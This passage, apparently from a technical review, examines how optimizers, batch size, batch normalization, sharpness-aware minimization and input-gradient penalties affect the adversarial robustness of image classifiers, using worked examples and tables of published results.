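Gradient descent never changes that weight, because its gradient is always a combination of the training inputs. Sign gradient descent can change it, because the sign of a gradient may not be such a combination. In Ma and colleagues' example, the learning rate is 0.01 and the starting weights on the three patterns are 0.01, −0.01 and 0.02. At first, all three pixel weights have gradients of the same sign, so sign gradient descent raises each by 0.01, which is a step along the first pattern. After 112 steps, the third pixel's gradient changes sign and the step becomes $0.01\times(1,1,-1)$. Part of each such step lies along the third pattern and lowers that pattern's weight by 0.0082.

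That continues until the first weight reaches its target at about step 640. After that, the steps alternate and their effects on the third weight cancel, so the error remains.

| | First pattern | Second pattern | Third pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Sign gradient descent, step 112 | 1.95 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Step 640 | 5.00 | 7.46 | −4.29 |
| Step 820 | 5.00 | 10.00 | −4.29 |
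| Gradient descent, final | 5.00 | 10.00 | 0.02 |

The squared length of the weights is about 143 for sign gradient descent and 125 for gradient descent, so the loss under attack is about 15% higher for sign gradient descent. Ma and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.146 in their simulation. Gradient descent is far slower and needs about 28,000 steps just to halve the error in the second weight. It also leaves the random starting weights on irrelevant patterns unchanged, so its solution would be fragile too if there were many such patterns and the starting weights were larger.

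For neural networks, Ma and colleagues replace the length of the weights with the Lipschitz constant, the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. Computing it exactly is intractable, so they multiply the constants of the individual layers to get an upper bound. Networks trained with SGD had the lowest bound on all seven datasets. On MNIST, for example, it was 3.8 for SGD, 5.8 for Adam and 6.2 for RMSProp.

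The bound is weak evidence about the cause, because scaling up the logits raises it without moving the decision boundary, so a comparison would also have to include the logit margins. Differences in the bound also don't match differences in accuracy well. On CIFAR-100, the bounds for SGD and Adam are almost equal, at 40.4 and 41.9, but their accuracies averaged over the perturbations are 55.7% and 45.3%.

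### Which optimizer resists which attack

For linear classifiers, an exact theory describes how the optimizer affects robustness. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on separable data approaches the boundary with the largest ℓ2 distance to the nearest training point. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) extends this result to other optimizers and norms.

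Steepest descent picks the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given length. The direction depends on the norm used to measure length. The ℓ2 norm gives ordinary gradient descent. The ℓ∞ norm gives sign gradient descent, since every weight may move by the full amount. The ℓ1 norm gives coordinate descent, which moves only the weight with the largest gradient. An earlier theorem shows that each method, run forever on the exponential loss, maximizes the smallest logit margin relative to the length of the weights, measured in that method's norm.

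The attacker's norm is a different one, called the dual. In a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary is

$$\frac{m}{\|w\|_1}\ \text{in ℓ∞},\qquad \frac{m}{\|w\|_2}\ \text{in ℓ2},\qquad \frac{m}{\|w\|_\infty}\ \text{in ℓ1}.$$

Sign gradient descent keeps the largest weight small, which protects against ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ1 attacker can change the image by only a fixed total amount, and does best to put all of that change into the pixel with the largest weight. Coordinate descent keeps the sum of the absolute weights small, which protects against ℓ∞ attacks such as FGSM.

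Take a training point at $(2,1)$ in one class and its mirror image at $(-2,-1)$ in the other, with a boundary through the origin. Each optimizer approaches a different direction, scaled here to a logit margin of 1:

| Optimizer | Weights | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | $(0.5,\,0)$ | **2.00** | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Gradient descent | $(0.4,\,0.2)$ | 1.67 | **2.24** | 2.50 |
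| Sign gradient descent | $(0.33,\,0.33)$ | 1.50 | 2.12 | **3.00** |

Faghri and colleagues found the same pattern on synthetic data with more dimensions than training points, and the differences grew with the number of dimensions per point. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) extends the analysis of steepest descent to adversarially trained linear models.

In this small example, gradient descent produces a more robust model than sign gradient descent in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, the two norms in which Ma and colleagues found SGD more robust. The theory also suggests that Adam might do better against ℓ1 attacks, which they did not test.

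There are two reasons not to rely on this for deep networks. Faghri and colleagues show that adding a single convolutional layer, while keeping the model linear, makes gradient descent favor resistance to perturbations whose Fourier coefficients are all small, instead of to perturbations with a small ℓ2 norm. Adam is also not quite sign gradient descent. Once the gradients fall far below the constant $10^{-8}$ in its denominator, Adam divides every weight's update by nearly the same number and behaves like SGD with momentum.

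In *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Khoury (2020) analyzes a linear least-squares problem in which the gap becomes extreme. One feature equals the label and two are always 1. Each positive training example also has one feature that no other example shares, and each negative example has five. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam give all these features weights of equal size, while SGD puts most of its weight on the feature that equals the label.

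With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, an ℓ∞ perturbation of about 0.011 can change the adaptive solution's answer on a new example that it classifies correctly. The SGD solution withstands perturbations of up to about 0.24. As the training set grows, the adaptive solution's threshold goes to zero and the SGD solution's approaches 0.25. The ideal classifier, which uses only the first feature, withstands anything below 1, so the SGD solution is still far from the best. The problem also differs from the image experiments in that the adaptive solution labels every new example positive, whereas real networks trained with Adam are about as accurate as those trained with SGD.

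Khoury then tested 40 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, half of them adversarially trained, and concluded that non-adaptive methods consistently produced more robust ones.

### Batch size and learning rate

In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) reported that training with large batches makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. They trained the same small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 16 to 2,048 images and attacked each trained version with FGSM.

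| Batch size | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 0.01 | FGSM, 0.02 | Curvature of the training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.7% | 42.7% | 30.4% | 0.64 |
| 64 | 77.3% | 44.8% | 32.6% | 0.77 |
| 256 | 78.5% | 34.9% | 20.0% | 3.3 |
| 512 | 79.3% | 25.1% | 12.9% | 17 |
| 2,048 | 77.3% | 16.3% | 3.8% | 80 |

The last column gives the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. It measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in the worst direction. Yao and colleagues linked the fragility of large-batch networks to this curvature.

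But curvature with respect to the weights is little direct evidence of how changing pixels affects a network. The average length of the input gradient on test images was 20.4 with batches of 16 and 18.1 with batches of 2,048, so the network trained with larger batches was more fragile but did not have steeper input gradients. FGSM is also a weak attack, although Yao and colleagues saw no difference when they used a ten-step version.

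Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2019), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*, reproduced the trend but removed it by raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, from 0.01 for batches of 64 to 0.32 for batches of 2,048. Accuracy under FGSM and PGD then stayed roughly constant across batch sizes on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

A short calculation suggests why the ratio matters. With $N$ training images and batches of $B$, an epoch has $N/B$ steps. If the average gradient is $\bar g$ and a single image's gradient varies around it with variance $s^2$, the weights move during one epoch by about

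$$\frac{N}{B}\,\eta\,\bar g=N\bar g\,\frac{\eta}{B},\qquad\text{with random variance}\qquad \frac{N}{B}\,\eta^2\,\frac{s^2}{B}=N s^2\Big(\frac{\eta}{B}\Big)^2.$$

How far the weights move in an epoch, and how noisy that movement is, depend on the learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$ only through the ratio $\eta/B$, as long as the gradient changes little within the epoch. Increasing the batch size at a fixed learning rate therefore reduces both the movement and the noise.

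Kamath and colleagues also found a case that contradicts the curvature explanation, which links sharp minima to fragile networks. When they trained another convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST with a fixed learning rate, larger batches led to higher curvature but also to higher accuracy under FGSM and PGD.

### Batch normalization

For each unit, batch normalization subtracts the average activation over the batch and divides by the standard deviation:

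$$\tilde h_i=\alpha\,\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta.$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's activation for image $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the batch mean and variance, $c$ is a small constant, and the network learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$. At test time, the layer normally replaces $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ with averages stored during training. People use batch normalization because it speeds up training and often improves clean accuracy.

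In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained networks with and without batch normalization and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD.

| Dataset and network | Batch normalization | Clean | Noise | PGD, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG with 8 layers | No | 92.6% | 83.6% | 27.1% |
| | Yes | 94.5% | 78.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG with 8 layers | No | 87.9% | 79% | 52.9% |
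| | Yes | 88.7% | 73% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | No | 94.6% | 69% | 20.3% |
| | Yes | 95.9% | 58% | 14.9% |

Batch normalization lowered accuracy under both PGD and random noise in every pair of networks, so the networks without it probably weren't more accurate just because their gradients were better hidden. Using the higher learning rates that batch normalization allows did not remove the gap. With longer training and a tenfold higher initial learning rate for the normalized network, a 13-layer VGG still had 28.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 40.3% without normalization.

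The results on ImageNet were less uniform. Under PGD, four pretrained VGG networks with batch normalization lost 8.5 to 11 points of top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five highest scores. They lost only 2.4 to 4.2 points of ordinary accuracy, and two of them did clearly better under noise.

Galloway and colleagues describe their tests as too limited for a formal security evaluation. They scaled the images to unit variance, so if their ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 applied to the scaled images, it corresponds to only about 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues tested networks at 2/255. Their SGD network on CIFAR-10 kept 21.3% accuracy without batch normalization and 9.1% with it. With Adam, batch normalization reduced accuracy from 13.9% to 3.8%. On SVHN, the SGD network's accuracy hardly changed, but the Adam network's fell from 47.5% to 32.8%.

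Researchers disagree about the cause. Galloway and colleagues argue that normalization discards information about the size of activations, which a network could otherwise use to tell clear images from ambiguous ones. They also cite a theoretical analysis in which batch normalization makes gradients explode in deep networks. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) emphasizes instead that adversarial images shift the statistics the layer estimates, and proposes a modified layer.

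### The gaps at the usual budgets

Most of these differences appear at budgets well below those that researchers use to test defenses. Ma and colleagues' largest budgets show what happens closer to the usual ones:

| Dataset and norm | Budget tested | Usual budget | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 31.5% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 8/255 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
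| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 16.3% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Imagenette, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 4/255 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Changing the optimizer is no substitute for adversarial training. All three CIFAR-10 networks have accuracy below 1% at 4/255, so they must also be below 1% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained networks that Bunzel collected average 53.4%.

The gaps matter when someone compares a new training method with an ordinary one. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network trained with SGD and no batch normalization keeps 21.3% accuracy, and one trained with Adam and batch normalization keeps 3.8%. A researcher who changed these settings along with the method under test could wrongly credit the method with a 17-point difference. The comparison network needs the same optimizer and normalization, and an equally carefully tuned learning rate.

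### Muon in adversarial training

The optimizer can still make a visible difference at 8/255 if the network also trains on adversarial examples. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, studied this with Muon, a recent optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It averages the gradient over time to get a matrix $M$, writes it as $P\Sigma V^\top$ (its singular value decomposition), and drops the sizes in $\Sigma$:

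$$W_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)W_t-\eta\,PV^\top.$$

Muon thus moves the weights equally far along every singular direction of $M$, much as sign gradient descent moves every weight equally far. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step.

Yan and colleagues prove that the largest singular value of a layer's weights cannot exceed the larger of its starting value and about $1/\lambda$. With their $\lambda$ of 0.0005, this bound is around 2,000 per layer, far too high to guarantee any useful robustness. They present the bound as a limit on unstable growth during training, not as a tight guarantee.

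The experiments used ten-step Auto-PGD. The table gives the accuracy of each run's best checkpoint on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, after adversarial training in the same norm. AdamW is Adam with separate weight decay. The last two networks are vision transformers.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8% | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1% | 42.5% | 46.7% |
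| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.1% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| ViT-B | 31.0% | 12.1% | 30.4% |
| ViT-L | 34.3% | 12.9% | 31.8% |

Muon did best on the two large convolutional networks and SGD on the other three. On WideResNet-34-10, sharpness-aware minimization reached 46.1%, within a point of Muon. AdamW's results on the transformers mostly reflect failed training, since those networks classified only 17% to 18% of clean images correctly. The choice of checkpoint mattered as much as the optimizer. On WideResNet-34-10, SGD's robust accuracy fell from 44.1% at its best checkpoint to 37.2% at the end of training.

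Yan and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. SGD again did best, keeping 22.2% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, compared with 19.0% for Muon and 7.6% for AdamW. The researchers suspect Muon needs more careful tuning at that scale.

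## Training for flat minima with sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes the weight gradient at slightly different weights. Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to improve clean accuracy, and others later found that it also makes networks harder to fool. The added robustness persists under AutoAttack at very small perturbation budgets but mostly disappears at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The usual explanation is that SAM makes the loss flat around the trained weights, but a network's loss can also be flat just because the network is very confident.

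### How SAM works

A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change a little, and sharp if it rises quickly. SAM looks for flat minima by repeating four steps:

1. Compute the weight gradient $g$ of a batch at the current weights $w$.
2. Move to $w+\rho\,g/\|g\|$, which is roughly the worst point within a distance $\rho$ of $w$.
3. Compute the gradient of the same batch there.
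4. Return to $w$ and take an ordinary training step with the second gradient.

The radius $\rho$ is unrelated to the privacy parameter in the section on clipping. SAM computes two gradients per step, which doubles the computation needed for training, but this is still far less than adversarial training with ten-step PGD requires.

SAM's training objective is

$$\min_w\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}L(w+v,\,x,\,y)\Big].$$

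The objective of adversarial training has the same form, but its inner maximum is over changes to the image instead of the weights. For a linear classifier and a single image with logit margin $m$, the worst change to the weights lowers the margin to $m-\rho\|x\|$, and the worst ℓ2 change to the image lowers it to $m-\varepsilon\|w\|$. In the four-pixel example from the first section, $\|x\|=1.12$ and $\|w\|=4.24$.

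| | Margin | Worst margin for SAM, $\rho=1$ | Worst margin under attack, $\varepsilon=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 | −0.22 | −0.37 |
| Weights multiplied by 10 | 9 | 7.88 | −3.73 |

Multiplying the weights by ten nearly eliminates the SAM loss but raises the adversarial loss, and it does not move the decision boundary. Training can therefore lower the SAM loss without making the classifier more robust, although weight decay limits how far the weights can grow.

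### Robustness at small budgets

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023) compared SAM with SGD and adversarial training, using a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and attacking the networks with ten steps of PGD. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) added AutoAttack and more datasets. Its main example uses CIFAR-100 with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. Accuracy under attack was 3.4% with Adam, 25.4% with SAM and 57.5% with ℓ2 adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 76.0%, 78.7% and 64.2%, respectively.

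This comparison flatters SAM in two ways. Adam is a weak baseline, since plain SGD kept 11.4%. The adversarially trained network had also trained at a budget of 128/255, four times the one in the test, which cost it clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also report adversarial training at smaller budgets:

| CIFAR-100 network | Clean | AutoAttack, ℓ2 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% |
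| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.5$ | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |

With a training budget of 16/255, adversarial training had 4.4 points less clean accuracy than SAM at $\rho=0.4$ but more than twice the robust accuracy. The gap in clean accuracy was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where Wei and colleagues found that the same kind of adversarial training had 94.5% clean accuracy and 84.5% accuracy under PGD at 32/255, compared with 94.7% and 64.4% for SAM. Both papers recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters most, but on CIFAR-10 its only clear advantage over mild adversarial training is that it takes less compute.

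Gradient masking probably does not explain SAM's lead over SGD, because the lead persists under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues also tried Pixle, a black-box attack that rearranges pixels. SAM with $\rho=0.4$ kept 14.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.0% for SGD. But SAM did not help with common corruptions such as fog and snow, where it averaged 32.6% with $\rho=0.3$, compared with 34.9% for SGD.

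The size of the gain depends on the network. In a comparison of architectures on CIFAR-10, SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.9 points on PreActResNet-18, but by only 2.4 on a WideResNet and 2.9 on a vision transformer. On Tiny ImageNet, PreActResNet-18's robust accuracy rose from 2.5% to 10.3%.

All these budgets are small. An ℓ2 budget of 32/255 is about 0.125, a quarter of the usual 0.5. The largest ℓ∞ budget in either paper is 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. Wei and colleagues report these accuracies under PGD:

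| Network | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 1/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 1/255 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 39.6% | 8.9% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 56.1% | 15.6% | 28.3% | 6.5% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 16/255 | 82.2% | 61.7% | 52.8% | 31.4% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 81.5% | 78.4% | 55.1% | 50.4% |

Doubling the budget cuts SAM's lead over SGD from 16.5 points to 6.7 on CIFAR-10, and from 14.7 to 4.8 on CIFAR-100. Neither paper tests SAM at 8/255, but true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so at 8/255 these networks have at most 15.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.5% on CIFAR-100. Their robust accuracy is probably close to zero, since the CIFAR-10 network that Ma and colleagues trained with SGD was already below 1% at 4/255.

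### One robust feature and many weak ones

Both papers explain the gain with a simple model in which the label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One robust feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Its value is always 1 or −1, so a small perturbation cannot change its sign. Each of $n$ weak features is a Gaussian variable with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. Together the weak features contain a lot of information about the label, but an attacker can remove it by shifting each of them by $\eta$.

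The classifier is linear. By symmetry, the weak features get equal weights, which the model fixes at 1, so only the robust feature's weight $w_1$ can vary. Clean accuracy is highest at

$$w_1^*=\frac{1}{2\eta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget $\varepsilon<\eta$, the attacker lowers the weak features' mean from $\eta$ to $\eta-\varepsilon$. Substituting this new mean into the formula multiplies the best weight by $\eta/(\eta-\varepsilon)$.

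SAM picks the $w_1$ that gives the highest accuracy after the worst change of up to $\rho$. Accuracy drops faster when $w_1$ is too small than when it is too large, so the best choice lies slightly above $w_1^*$. For small $\rho$, the two papers calculate that SAM multiplies the weight by about

$$1+\tfrac23\rho^2.$$

This formula contains a mistake. The derivative of the accuracy includes the factor $e^{-w_1^2/(2n)}$, but the proofs later use $e^{-w_1^2}$ instead. With the correct factor, the same steps give $1+\rho^2/(3n)$. SAM still increases the robust feature's weight, but the increase is $2n$ times smaller than in the published formula.

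Take $p=0.9$, $\eta=0.1$ and 100 weak features, with $\rho=0.4$ for SAM and $\varepsilon=0.05$ for both adversarial training and the attack.

| | Multiplier | Robust feature's weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 11.0 | 93.0% | 87.8% |
| SAM, published formula | 1.107 | 12.2 | 92.9% | 88.5% |
| SAM, corrected formula | 1.0005 | 11.0 | 93.0% | 87.8% |
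| Adversarial training | 2 | 22.0 | 91.1% | 90.1% |

SAM would need a radius of about 1.2 to match adversarial training here, according to the published formula. The corrected formula gives about 17, which is larger than the weight itself and far outside the range where the approximation holds.

The theory therefore does not explain the size of the measured effect. Even the published formula predicts a gain of less than one point in accuracy under attack in this example, while SAM gained 14 points over SGD on CIFAR-100. The two values of $\rho$ are not really comparable, since the model changes one weight and SAM spreads its change over millions.

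The model also mispredicts SAM's effect on clean accuracy. In the model, ordinary training already finds the weight with the highest clean accuracy, so SAM can only lower that accuracy, but in the experiments SAM usually raised it. The model leaves out overfitting, the problem SAM was designed to reduce. Its features are also fixed, so it cannot capture any robustness that SAM gains by learning better features.

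### From flat weights to stable inputs

Both papers also give an informal argument based on one linear layer with weights $W$. Perturbing the layer's input $x$ by $\delta$ changes its output from $Wx$ to $Wx+W\delta$, and perturbing its weights by $V$ changes the output to $Wx+Vx$. If the rest of the network tolerates the change $Vx$, it should also tolerate a similar change $W\delta$.

This can be made exact. The weight change

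$$V=\frac{W\delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}$$

has the same effect on the output as $\delta$, and its size is $\|W\delta\|/\|x\|$. If the network classifies an image correctly after every weight change up to size $\rho$ in its first layer, it also withstands every ℓ2 perturbation of the image up to

$$\frac{\rho\,\|x\|}{\|W\|},$$

where $\|W\|$ is the most that the layer can stretch a vector.

SAM provides much less than this argument requires. It looks for one weight change that raises the average loss over a batch, while an attacker can choose a different perturbation for every image. The distance over which the guarantee holds also shrinks as the weights grow. If the argument is applied to a later layer, $x$ is that layer's input, so the guarantee does not apply directly to changes in the image.

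### Flatness in adversarially trained networks

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found a strong link between flatness and robustness, but only among adversarially trained networks. They changed the weights of CIFAR-10 networks in ten random directions, by up to half the length of each layer's weights. For each changed network, they made new adversarial examples and measured how much the loss on them rose. Across networks, this rise correlated at 0.85 with the loss on adversarial examples before the change. The correlation was 0.54 when they used the worst weight change they could find instead of random ones.

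These figures concern the flatness of the adversarial loss. SAM without adversarial training flattens only the clean loss, and Stutz and colleagues write that flatness of the clean loss cannot be expected to correlate with robustness.

They also show why raw curvature is a poor measure. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which Yao and colleagues used in their study of batch size, was 1,990 for the standard adversarially trained network. Rescaling the weights changed it to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness. Their own measure avoids this problem by making the change to each layer's weights proportional to the norm of those weights.

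Much of the link between flat minima and robustness comes from overfitting. Late in adversarial training, robustness on test images often declines while robustness on training images keeps improving, and the minimum becomes sharper. Adversarial weight perturbation, which adds a SAM-like step to adversarial training, reduces this decline. At the end of training, models trained with it had 45.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 37.2% for standard adversarial training. With early stopping, the figures were 46.4% and 45.4%, so the advantage shrank from 8.5 percentage points to 1.0.

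Entropy-SGD, another method that seeks flat minima, produced the flattest of the 19 networks that Stutz and colleagues list, measured using random weight changes. With early stopping, its robust accuracy was 43.1%, lower than that of standard adversarial training.

### The uncanny valley

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, measured flatness at adversarial examples. They trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacked them with ten steps of PGD at 8/255, and computed the relative sharpness of the last layer after each step. On CIFAR-10, this sharpness rose until the predicted label changed, peaked around the third step and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising. The attack ended in a flat region where the network was confidently wrong, which they call an uncanny valley.

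The reason is visible in the formula for relative sharpness. For an image with class probabilities $p_j$ and features $\phi$ (the inputs to the last layer), the relative sharpness of last-layer weights $w$ is

$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j).$$

The sum is largest when the network is undecided and vanishes when one class has nearly all the probability, whether or not that class is correct. With two classes, it changes like this as an attack lowers the logit margin:

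| Logit margin | 5 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.007 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 10 |
| $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$ | 0.013 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.013 | 0.00009 |

High confidence can therefore flatten the loss without making the classifier more robust. Multiplying the four-pixel classifier's weights by ten makes $\|w\|^2$ 100 times larger, but the sum falls from 0.41 to 0.00025. Relative sharpness drops by a factor of about 17, yet the decision boundary does not move. The same saturation can hide gradients from an attacker.

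Adversarial training moves the flat regions farther from the image. In a WideResNet adversarially trained at 6/255 or more, PGD with a budget of 12/255 ended in sharp regions. It reached flat regions only with a budget of 24/255 and 50 steps.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, tested the effect of confidence directly. They multiplied the last-layer weights of a trained ResNet-18 by factors from 0.25 to 50 and followed the loss along the path of a weak PGD attack. With a factor of 50, the loss in their example stayed almost constant for much of the path and then rose sharply. Nayebi and Ganguli had seen similar flat stretches and abrupt changes in their saturated networks.

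Flatness does say something about the immediate surroundings of an image. Walter and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a perturbation of ℓ2 size $\|\delta\|$ raises the loss by at most

$$A\,\kappa\,\|\delta\|^2+B\,\|\delta\|^3,$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend on how quickly the features can change with the image. Reducing $\kappa$ to zero removes only the first term, so flatness in the last layer cannot protect against features that change too quickly. In the unscaled ResNet-18, images with lower sharpness did tend to have wider flat regions around them, but these regions were still too narrow to prevent the attack from changing the label.

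## Penalizing the input gradient on clean data

The methods in the previous sections change how training updates a network's weights, and any effect on the input gradient is indirect. Gradient regularization adds the size of the input gradient to the training loss, which directly penalizes sensitivity to changes in the pixels. Under AutoAttack, the best networks trained this way come within five percentage points of the accuracy of adversarially trained networks. But gradient masking can also produce a small input gradient, so these results need careful checking.

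### From the worst-case loss to a penalty

A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $\nabla_x L\cdot\delta$. If every pixel may change by at most $\varepsilon$, this is largest when each pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, which is the FGSM step. Each pixel then adds $\varepsilon$ times the absolute value of its gradient entry, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1 .$$

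The last term is the penalty. For an ℓ2 budget, the ℓ2 norm of the gradient replaces the ℓ1 norm. Adversarial training minimizes the left side by running an attack, while gradient regularization minimizes the right side at the clean image.

For the four-pixel classifier from the first section, the clean loss is 0.34 and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is 2.3. With a budget of 0.15, the formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.69. The true worst-case loss is higher, at 0.85, because the cross-entropy loss curves upward as the margin falls.

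Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced a way to train with such a penalty in 1991, originally to improve accuracy on new data. Double backpropagation has three steps:

1. Run the image through the network and backpropagate the loss to the pixels. This gives the input gradient.
2. Add the norm of this gradient to the loss.
3. Backpropagate the total to the weights, including through the calculation in step 1.

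The third step takes the derivative of a derivative, which makes training slower. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) found that this step slightly more than doubled the time per batch, while adversarial training with FGSM nearly tripled it.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid second derivatives by comparing the loss at two nearby points:

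$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2\approx\left(\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2 .$$

Here $d$ is the input gradient scaled to length 1, and $h$ is a step of 0.01. Training treats $d$ as a constant, so two ordinary rounds of backpropagation are enough. On CIFAR-10 networks, this method was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

To defend against ℓ∞ attacks, $d$ follows the signs of the gradient. The second point is then an FGSM image with a very small perturbation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image changes by less than a twentieth of one brightness step.

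### When a small gradient is misleading

A one-pixel image is enough to show what can go wrong. Let $t$ be the distance an attacker moves the pixel toward the boundary. The table compares four classifiers, each described by its logit margin after a change of $t$.

| Logit margin | Slope of the loss at $t=0$ | Distance to the boundary | Estimated loss at $t=0.2$ | Actual loss at $t=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
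| $2-20t$ | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 2.1 |
| $10-20t$ | 0.0009 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 |
| $10-100t$ | 0.0045 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 10 |
| $2-200t^2$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 6.0 |

The penalty is large for the first classifier and small for the other three, but only the second is more robust than the first. The third classifier uses the first's logits multiplied by five, which saturates the softmax and flattens the loss. The fourth is flat at the image but drops steeply away from it. Training could reduce the penalty by moving toward any of the last three.

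Saturation like that of the third classifier occurs even in ordinary networks. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba attacked a normally trained ResNet-50 with ten-step PGD on 10,000 ImageNet images. The network still classified about 25 of them correctly. The input gradients of these images had an average ℓ1 norm of 0.03, compared with about 3,000 for the images on which the attack succeeded. AutoAttack then reduced accuracy to zero.

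One remedy is to penalize the slopes of the logits, before the softmax flattens them. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each pixel, and the penalty is the sum of its squared entries, $\|J\|_F^2$. Multiplying the logits by five now makes the penalty 25 times larger, so the third classifier no longer has an advantage. The fourth still does, because its logits are also flat at the image.

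Finlay and Oberman give a condition that rules out all the bad cases. Let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the largest error that a straight-line estimate of the margin can make over a distance of $\varepsilon$. Then no perturbation smaller than $\varepsilon$ changes the prediction if

$$m-\omega(\varepsilon)\;\ge\;\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m\|_* ,$$

where the star stands for the norm that matches the attack, such as ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ budget. A robust network therefore needs a large margin, a small slope and little curvature. For the fourth classifier, $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is $200\varepsilon^2$ and the slope is zero, so the condition holds up to $\varepsilon=0.1$, which is the exact distance to the boundary.

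Nobody can compute $\omega$ exactly for a real network, so Finlay and Oberman estimate it by sampling, which means their figures are no longer guarantees. For one CIFAR-10 network, the estimate implied an error rate of at most 55.3% at a budget of 8/255, but attacks produced an error rate of 58.7%.

### Early tests against weak attacks

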